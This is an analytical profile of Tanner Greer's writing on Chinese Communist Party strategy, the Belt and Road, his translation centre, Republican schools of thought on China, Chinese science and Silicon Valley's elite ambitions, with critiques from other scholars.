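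Two years later, in *The Belt and Road Strategy Has Backfired on Xi* (2020), Greer questioned whether Xi directed the initiative at all. After the 2008 financial crisis, local governments, state-owned companies and state banks had built infrastructure all over China. By the early 2010s the returns were falling, industries such as cement and aluminium had more than 30 per cent overcapacity, and the banks had about $3 trillion in unused foreign reserves. The builders were already looking for customers abroad when Xi gave their projects a name. Greer thinks Xi hoped to steer the money towards strategic places and to make ordinary construction deals look like foreign endorsements of China's model.

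Officials mostly failed to steer the projects. They told project managers to favour six "economic corridors", but one analysis of 173 projects found no significant link between the corridors and project activity outside Pakistan. About 30 per cent of the investment between 2014 and 2018 went to Singapore, South Korea and Israel, none of which is on a corridor. Greer gives the total as $148 trillion, presumably meaning billion. In 2013 officials in the Chinese region of Guangxi and their corporate partners financed a port and industrial park in Malaysia. Two years later, neighbouring Guangdong agreed to fund a rival port there.

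The publicity worked against Xi. Foreign governments saw a master plan and blamed him for bad loans and corrupt contracts, while few people in China dared to criticise projects that carried his name. He suffered the consequences of "a strategy he could proclaim but could not implement". Greer explains in *Rethink What You Know About Xi's Belt and Road* that slogans guide officials best when they have no competing incentives, but in this case there were billions of dollars to be made.

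He seems to have discovered this important limit on his method only gradually. In July 2020 he put the Belt and Road first in a list of policies that followed from Xi's theory of history, but by October he was arguing that Xi's directives had hardly affected the initiative. Other scholars still disagree about it. Cavanna (2019), in the Texas National Security Review, argues that it is "much more coherent, potent, and resilient" than many believe, partly because the state controls the companies involved. Garcia and Guerreiro (2024), in *What American Policymakers Misunderstand about the Belt and Road Initiative*, side with Greer. They studied Yunnan province and its neighbours, and found that Chinese provinces and foreign governments had done much to shape the projects.

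### Is Party language only ritual?

The obvious objection to Greer's method is that communist officials recite these phrases because they have to, and decide things for other reasons. The historian Joseph Torigian makes a careful version of this objection in *Xi Jinping and Ideology*. He thinks ignoring ideology in China would be a mistake, but sees serious problems in linking it to specific actions. An explanation based on ideology alone leaves out politics and chance, and outsiders have often misjudged ideology's role in Leninist states. The life of Xi's father, a senior Party official, shows how hard it is to place a Chinese leader on an ideological spectrum. The Institute for Peace & Diplomacy takes the related view, in *Unraveling China's Grand Strategy* (2025), that geography, resources and capabilities explain China's aims better than ideology does.

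Greer replies by pointing to where Xi says these things. Xi has twice summoned the Politburo, the military's commanders and every serving ambassador to Beijing to hear his views on foreign affairs, and he opened both meetings by discussing the trends of history. Greer writes that nobody would bring all those people home "just to bore them with the latest propaganda". He compares the speeches to "instruction manuals".

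Greer defended the method again at a panel in Washington, and the Center for Strategic Translation published a transcript. He compared Party language to the acronyms in American defence documents, which look like a code but have to make sense to a 19-year-old Marine. A Party directive, he said, likewise has to make sense to "Mr. Wang in rural Gansu". The historian David Ownby agreed that there was no secret code, but called the language "ritualized" and closer to scripture. Rolland also compared it to scripture, and said she studied the scholars who interpret it, reading 50 or 100 papers to find their common themes.

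These replies are convincing about what the texts are for, but they don't fully answer Torigian. An official can understand an instruction and ignore it, as happened with the Belt and Road, and a leader can have several reasons for the same policy. A Chinese leader with no interest in Marx might have chosen peaceful development in the 2000s because trade was making China rich. Greer's evidence is stronger on what Xi wants his officials to believe than on whether those beliefs decide what China does.

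### The Center for Strategic Translation

In 2020 Greer wrote that translation was "not the real bottleneck", because most of what Xi says is eventually translated into English, and that explaining it was harder. Two years later he founded a translation centre that put much of its effort into explanation.

His case for it in Palladium rested on two problems. Foreign scholars could no longer do field surveys, use archives or interview officials in China, so they had to read published texts closely, as their predecessors had in the Cold War. Meanwhile, China had become important to people in finance, trade and defence who couldn't read Chinese and never would. Greer thought they had a right to take part in the debate, but only with access to the evidence. He included his own journalism in the problem, because his readers got his summary of other scholars' summaries of Chinese sources.

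The American Governance Foundation, which publishes Palladium, launched the Center for Strategic Translation with an event in San Francisco on 12 November 2022. Greer described its selection process as "fairly informal" in *Parsing China*, an interview with City Journal. The staff picked a topic, such as the lessons the Party drew from the Soviet collapse, and read dozens of essays by Chinese academics, who can speak more plainly than officials because nobody mistakes their views for policy. They then commissioned translations of five to eight that seemed representative. The Party already translates most of its highest-ranking documents, so the Center looked a level or two lower for official texts, at Politburo members' essays, military newspapers and teaching materials for cadres. One early choice was a chapter on "political security" from a 2022 study guide, which warns that hostile forces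 want to start a "color revolution", a popular uprising like those that toppled several post-Soviet governments.

The Center's first published set contains six pieces from a 2019 round-table at which Beijing academics discussed the slogan "great changes unseen in a century". In *Introducing the Center for Strategic Translation*, Greer (2022) highlights Xie Tao's piece, translated by Dylan Levi King. Xie, an America expert with a doctorate from Northwestern University, argues that the American left provoked right-wing populism by putting identity ahead of economic redistribution, and expects the populist era to last another ten or twenty years. Xie also argues that Americans can't see their own decline because they think their country is exceptional, so they make China a scapegoat.

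An English reader might take Xie's essay for one professor's opinion of Donald Trump. The Center therefore added footnotes and an introduction to the round-table and the slogan, and linked the text to a glossary that gives the history and current meaning of Party terms. The slogan is shorthand for the Party's judgement that the United States is losing its leading position, as Britain did a century ago. With this context, readers can see that the essay is part of a discussion of why that is happening and what it means for China. The essay still isn't Party policy, and Greer warns readers not to confuse the two.

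Translators also have a lot of power because they choose the texts and how to word them. At the Washington panel, Jude Blanchette, who helped run a similar project at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), said that people on all sides dig up single documents to support a story about China. Poor translations can also mislead readers. *Translation Matters*, from CSIS, examines a November 2020 State Department study that based its conclusions about China's long-term intentions partly on a problematic translation. Greer's introductions and footnotes help readers judge a text's authority, but can't show them what his center decided not to translate.

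### The move to the Council on Foreign Relations

Greer was still director of the Center on 30 July 2024, when the Foreign Policy Research Institute named him a non-resident fellow in *Announcing a New Asia Program Fellow*. The institute later changed the job in his profile to deputy director of the Open Source Observatory, so he moved to the Council on Foreign Relations some time after July 2024.

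The China Open Source Observatory describes its task as "locating, translating, and annotating" documents of historic or strategic value that exist only in Chinese, almost the same words the Center for Strategic Translation used. Both promise introductory essays, glossaries and commentaries for readers with no special knowledge of China, and both include education in their mission. The Center planned seminars from the summer of 2023 to teach journalists, graduate students and government analysts how to read Party documents. Greer works at the Council alongside Rush Doshi, who directs the China Strategy Initiative.

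All this makes the Observatory look like the Center's successor, with the same method and some of the same text, but it doesn't prove that the American Governance Foundation formally handed over the Center's translations, staff or money.

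## Work since 2024 on American China policy, science and technology

In Washington, Greer could ask officials directly what they thought, which foreigners can rarely do with Chinese Communist Party officials. For *Obscurity By Design*, which the Foreign Policy Research Institute published in March 2025, he interviewed more than thirty Republicans off the record, including congressional aides, think-tank researchers, former Trump officials, members of the transition team and nominees for the new administration. He had published a preview, *The Battle to Shape Trump's China Policy* (2024), just before the election. He admits in *The Eight Tribes of Trump and China* (2025) that he did this as a precaution, because interest in Trump's circle might have disappeared if Trump had lost.

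### Eight Republican views of China

Greer's interviewees agreed that China was America's biggest foreign policy problem, that the armed forces weren't ready for it, and that trade had built up a rival while weakening American industry. They often supported the same policies for different reasons. One official might want a tariff to protect an industry, another to weaken the Chinese government, and a third to have something to trade away in negotiations.

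Greer found two separate debates, one about geopolitics and one about economics, and found that specialists in one seldom followed the other. As senators, for example, Marco Rubio and JD Vance were close allies on industrial policy, but Greer can't easily imagine Vance sponsoring Rubio's human rights bills on Hong Kong and the Uyghurs. He therefore drew a separate grid for each debate, each with four schools.

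The first axis of the geopolitical grid sorts people by how much strength they think the United States can muster. Pessimists point to steel output, ship numbers and interest on the national debt, and conclude that the country must limit its commitments. Optimists think these problems result from bad choices that a president can reverse. The second axis separates those who argue mainly about power from those who argue about values. On the economic grid, one axis separates people who think new technology will decide the contest with China from those who think manufacturing as a whole will. The other sorts people by whether they trust federal officials to run an industrial policy.

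| Debate | School | Starting point | What it wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | Primacists | Optimism, power | Strong alliances and more military spending |
| Geopolitics | Prioritizers | Pessimism, power | China ahead of all other threats, and a stable détente |
| Geopolitics | Crusaders | Optimism, values | Defence of a democratic order, with no lasting compromise |
| Geopolitics | Culture Warriors | Pessimism, values | A modest foreign policy and a fight with the establishment at home |
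| Economics | Industrialists | Manufacturing, trust in the state | Subsidies and planning to rebuild industry broadly |
| Economics | Techno-nationalists | Technology, trust in the state | Government support for a few critical technologies |
| Economics | Trade Warriors | Manufacturing, distrust of the state | Tariffs, which need few new officials |
| Economics | Dynamists | Technology, distrust of the state | Deregulation and a reformed civil service |

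Michael Anton, the incoming director of policy planning at the State Department, had written that "the brass is woke and incompetent", which makes him a pessimist about American power. Greer also cites him as one of the Culture Warriors who fear nuclear war, which most Prioritizers think unlikely. Anton had argued against fighting for Taiwan too, but that alone wouldn't show which school he belongs to, since Greer found that views on Taiwan cut across the schools. So do views on chip export controls and the stakes of the race to develop artificial intelligence (AI).

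Greer stresses that the schools are his own constructs and that many people fall between them. Readers can't check how he sorted anonymous interviewees, although he cites public statements for most of the positions.

Greer thinks Trump gains from the rivalry. A member of the transition team told him that Trump likes strong subordinates with conflicting views and "wants to pick the winner of each battle". Greer says this makes the president a "kingmaker" whose officials can't rely on any victory lasting. In his first term, Trump had six secretaries or acting secretaries of defence and four national security advisers.

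The first test came within a week, when Trump announced his "Liberation Day" tariffs on 2 April 2025. They covered the whole world, not just China, and were apparently a triumph for the Trade Warriors. Schneider, Ottinger and Welch (2025), introducing an interview with Greer in *EMERGENCY POD*, noted that the White House had also just fired National Security Council staff whom the activist Laura Loomer considered disloyal. According to the Reagan Foundation's *Winning the Competition, Not the Negotiation*, Trump had not planned for Beijing to retaliate through its control of rare earths, and that leverage has affected his China policy ever since.

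This fits the most striking finding in Greer's report. His interviewees' debates were mostly about America, and although they could discuss how Beijing might respond to American policy when he asked, none brought it up themselves.

The scheme explains the truce that followed less well. In May 2026, when Trump visited China, the National Committee on American Foreign Policy (NCAFP, 2026) wrote that he was treating China as a major-power peer and had held back new export controls. Prioritizers and Culture Warriors had both wanted détente, but the Prioritizers wanted it to rest on military deterrence. Trump instead discussed arms sales to Taiwan with Beijing and called them a "very good negotiating chip", which the Reagan Foundation's *Slouching Toward Beijing* condemned as a concession. Thomas Shattuck pointed out in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *FPRI Experts React* (2026) that Trump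 made no major change to longstanding Taiwan policy at the summit itself.

Greer was right that the disagreements would continue. In July, CNAS's *After the Trump-Xi Summit, What's Next for the U.S. and China?* (2026) still described divisions within the government, along with new friction over investment and export controls. But neither grid includes Chinese leverage, which probably did more to produce the truce than any of the eight schools. The kingmaker theory is also hard to disprove, because almost any decision can be described as Trump choosing a winner.

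### China's bet on a scientific revolution

Greer had already written about what Beijing expected from the competition. Greer and Yu (2024), in *Xi Believes China Can Win a Scientific Revolution*, an essay for Foreign Policy, tried to explain why the Party was answering an economic slowdown with laboratories and factories. It appeared on 30 April 2024. (Greer's own publications list says 2025, but he was already discussing the essay on his blog in May 2024.)

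China's government work report of March 2024 put modernising industry and strengthening science ahead of domestic demand, although many Western economists thought the country invested too much and consumed too little. In his companion post, *Xi Jinping's Plan to Save China Through Science* (2024), Greer traces this plan to three beliefs held by China's leaders: that science and technology matter most to national strength, that they advance in sudden leaps, rewarding whoever moves first, and that a new leap has begun. He doesn't believe the leaders simply failed to understand the economists.

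The Party supports this with a simple version of modern history, in which Britain led the first industrial revolution and dominated the nineteenth century, and the United States led in later technologies and dominated the twentieth. China's Qing dynasty missed its chance, and foreign powers humiliated it. Xi told scientists in 2016 that China had "missed technological revolution time and again", and he intends it to take part in the next one.

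Greer and Yu call this a gamble that a new industrial revolution is coming and that China will lead it. They warn that communist governments in Europe also bet on new technology to reverse slowing growth. Those governments failed to build competitive industries, and by the 1980s they faced austerity and then collapse. Greer later called this ending to the paper "a bit weaselly" because he wasn't sure whether the Chinese plan would work.

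In one chapter, researchers at China's main intelligence think tank attributed the rise of great powers almost entirely to productivity and technology, and wrote little about armies or alliances. Greer drew one conclusion about war from this: if the leadership agrees, it won't know for years whether its strategy has worked, and would do best if those years were peaceful. This is weak evidence against an early attack on Taiwan, because the think tank doesn't speak for the whole Party and Greer himself treated Taiwan as an exception to Beijing's preference for economic tools.

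### What Greer says about AI

The companion post also contains his fullest remarks on AI. "This is not all about AI," he writes of the Chinese plan. He found that Chinese leaders mentioned AI as one of many promising technologies, alongside materials science, plant breeding, neuroscience, quantum computing, green energy and aerospace, and that Xi didn't favour any of them in his speeches. Xi had adopted the idea of a new industrial revolution years before ChatGPT made AI fashionable.

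Greer and Yu acknowledged that AI might give China the new source of growth it needs, if the forecasts were even roughly right. Greer had doubts, though, as he thinks the digital revolution changed much less than people suppose. He reserves the comparison with the Industrial Revolution for changes in the physical basis of life, such as "Mud to concrete. Wood to steel." AI would qualify only if it led to advances in more fundamental fields such as energy or materials. He gives the example of synthetic spider silk replacing the steel in skyscrapers.

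He wrote this in 2024, and his test may be too narrow. Kabaservice (2026), in *What Silicon Valley can learn from the Eastern Establishment*, agrees that information technology has so far changed fewer areas of life than steam or electricity did. But he notes that serious observers now wonder whether AI could replace so much human work that labour's share of national income falls almost to zero. That would be an upheaval on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, even if builders still used steel.

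### Counting scientific papers

By 2026 Greer was much more confident about Chinese science. *China and the Future of Science*, which he adapted that March from a speech to American technologists, argues that leading the next technological revolution has replaced getting rich as the Party's main purpose. The new Five-Year Plan calls for research spending to grow by more than 7 per cent a year. Greer shows how far China has already come with three rankings based on scientific publications:

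- The Leiden Ranking counts each university's papers among the most cited tenth in their fields. Six of the top ten universities were American in the late 2000s. Now Harvard, in third place, is the only one. Zhejiang University is first, and Chinese universities hold seven of the other places.
- In the Nature Index, all 25 leading institutions in chemistry are Chinese, as are 19 of the top 20 in the geosciences and 18 of the top 25 in the physical sciences. The United States still leads in biology.
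- The Australian Strategic Policy Institute tracks research on 74 advanced technologies. According to Greer, most of the ten leading institutions are Chinese in 66 of them, and all ten are in fields such as drone operations and undersea communications.

He adds that China now produces almost twice as many doctorates in science and engineering as the United States, and that Chinese students earn up to a fifth of the American ones.

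Such figures can overstate quality. Greer anticipates the objections that the rankings leave out classified and most corporate research, that Chinese scientists are under intense pressure to publish, and that some belong to "citation cartels" that cite each other's work to raise their scores. He adds in a footnote that the Leiden figures measure volume, so they favour institutions that publish a great deal, and that measures based on the proportion of highly cited papers are "far friendlier to the United States". He doesn't think this changes his argument.

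His main reply compares Chinese science to AI. Whenever a new model comes out, people list its flaws and miss how fast the models are improving. He told the technologists, "History is made by the trend-line," and he thinks the same is true of Chinese science.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Chinese science will always be second-rate, but it doesn't address flaws in the measure itself. If citation cartels grew along with Chinese publishing, they inflated some of the upward trend. Greer's industrial examples are better evidence. Chinese researchers began to dominate academic work on batteries more than a decade ago, and China now makes 80 per cent of the world's battery cells. It has 102 nuclear reactors running or under construction, up from fewer than 30 fifteen years ago, and its cost per reactor has fallen. But Greer chose successes, and subsidies or long practice at building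 reactors might explain them just as well as published research does.

In the speech, Greer also leaves open whether scientific leadership will bring China the growth and power it wants, which was the uncertain part of the bet in 2024. He says he didn't have time for that question. He claims only that the laboratories, equipment and trained scientists would still be there if Xi died tomorrow.

### Silicon Valley's reading list

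The technologists who invited Greer to speak are also one of his subjects. *The Silicon Valley Canon* (2024) begins with a joke that people in Washington never read books, they just write them. A Washington expert gains authority by knowing one small subject better than anyone else, and a book proves that mastery. Technologists distrust such authority because their heroes overturned industries run by experts. They prefer big ideas that apply to many fields, so they read widely or pretend to.

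The essay began with a remark by the writer Jasmine Sun about a "vague tech canon". Greer asked his Twitter followers to define it, and Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, replied with a list of 43 books and websites. The list includes science fiction, business advice, works on general scientific principles, and many histories and biographies of ambitious people, from John D. Rockefeller to Elon Musk.

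Greer compares these biographies to Plutarch's lives of famous Greeks and Romans. He thinks they provide moral education of the kind the Greek city-states called *paideia*, in which young people learned what greatness meant by seeing whom their community honoured. The idea is attractive, but it rests on little more than a few lists and Greer's acquaintance with the people concerned. Greer doubts that the average founder has read all the books, and Collison had tried to list influential ideas, not books people ought to read.

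The political scientist Henry Farrell took the canon more seriously as a guide to politics. In *Silicon Valley's Reading List Reveals Its Political Ambitions*, published in Programmable Mutter, he connected the canon to Musk's campaign to cut the federal government, which he saw as Silicon Valley's latest attempt to remake politics in its own image.

### Could technologists become a governing class?

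Greer wants technologists to have political ambitions, but more patient ones. In *The Making of a Techno-Nationalist Elite*, published in the winter 2025 issue of American Affairs, he reviews *The Technological Republic* by Alexander Karp, the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska. They argue that America's engineers owe their fortunes to their country but waste their talent on consumer gadgets, and should work with the state on national goals. Greer mostly agrees, but objects that they never explain how a generation of engineers might come to feel loyal to their country.

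His own explanation starts before the Civil War, when rich Americans thought of themselves mainly as leaders of their own states. By 1860, no more than six railroads crossed a state line. The war united northern politicians, officers, bankers and industrialists in one national cause and broke the power of the southern planters, who had opposed industry. The victors and their descendants became known as the Eastern Establishment, and Greer credits them with guiding America's rise for about seventy years.

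They did this partly through the Republican Party, which gave railroad and telegraph companies more than 120 million acres of land and protected manufacturers with tariffs. The tariffs also funded Union veterans' pensions, which kept Midwestern farmers in the coalition. Friendly courts helped create a single national market. The families intermarried and sent their sons to new boarding schools such as Groton and Choate, where boys born after the war learned the values of those who had fought it.

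Greer concludes from this that a governing class needs a political coalition, a shared economic base, and institutions and customs of its own. Karp and Zamiska's main practical proposal is to restore a core curriculum in Western civilisation at leading universities. Greer calls this "thin gruel" and points out that John Calhoun, a leading defender of the slaveholding South, had read Plato and Homer without becoming a nationalist.

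Greer is harsher still about what the book avoids. Karp and Zamiska urge technologists to defend a vision of the good life but don't offer one. Greer complains that they don't take a side on visas for skilled immigrants or say "what principles should govern the relationship between artificial intelligence and the American polity". Greer doesn't answer that question either. In *Book Notes*, the blunter version on his blog, he says he often wanted to shake Karp by the jacket and yell, "Tell me something you actually believe!"

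In his reply for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, Kabaservice praises Greer's research but argues that Greer makes the old elite look too united. The elite's companies competed viciously, and reformers fought its power almost from the start. Republican presidents joined them, and the Supreme Court upheld the break-up of Standard Oil in 1911. Members of the same family also disagreed. The head of the Corning glassworks refused to hire college graduates, so his sons secretly recruited scientists and kept the firm solvent.

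Kabaservice prefers the establishment that existed between 1940 and 1970. Because of the Depression and the Second World War, it had come to accept higher taxes and some regulation, and its members served presidents of both parties. The economy grew faster and society was more equal in those years than between 1870 and 1940.

Kabaservice argues persuasively that the elite was divided, and Greer's own essay describes Republicans having to defend the gold standard against a "tidal wave" of populist opposition. But Kabaservice accepts that the establishment succeeded by combining wealth, political power and a common culture, so he does not refute Greer's three requirements. In practice, they disagree about political parties. Greer thinks technologists need a coalition to which they owe loyalty, while Kabaservice wants the industry to stay above partisanship because he thinks an open alliance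 with Trump's Republicans would invite Democrats to punish Silicon Valley when they return to power.

### Books

Greer has named one book in progress, *Folly*, which he describes on his author page as "a history of the American people in the 21st century". He gives no publisher or publication date. The page's information about his job is out of date, so its information about the book may be out of date too. Neither that page nor a more recent note about him in American Affairs mentions a book on the Party's strategy.
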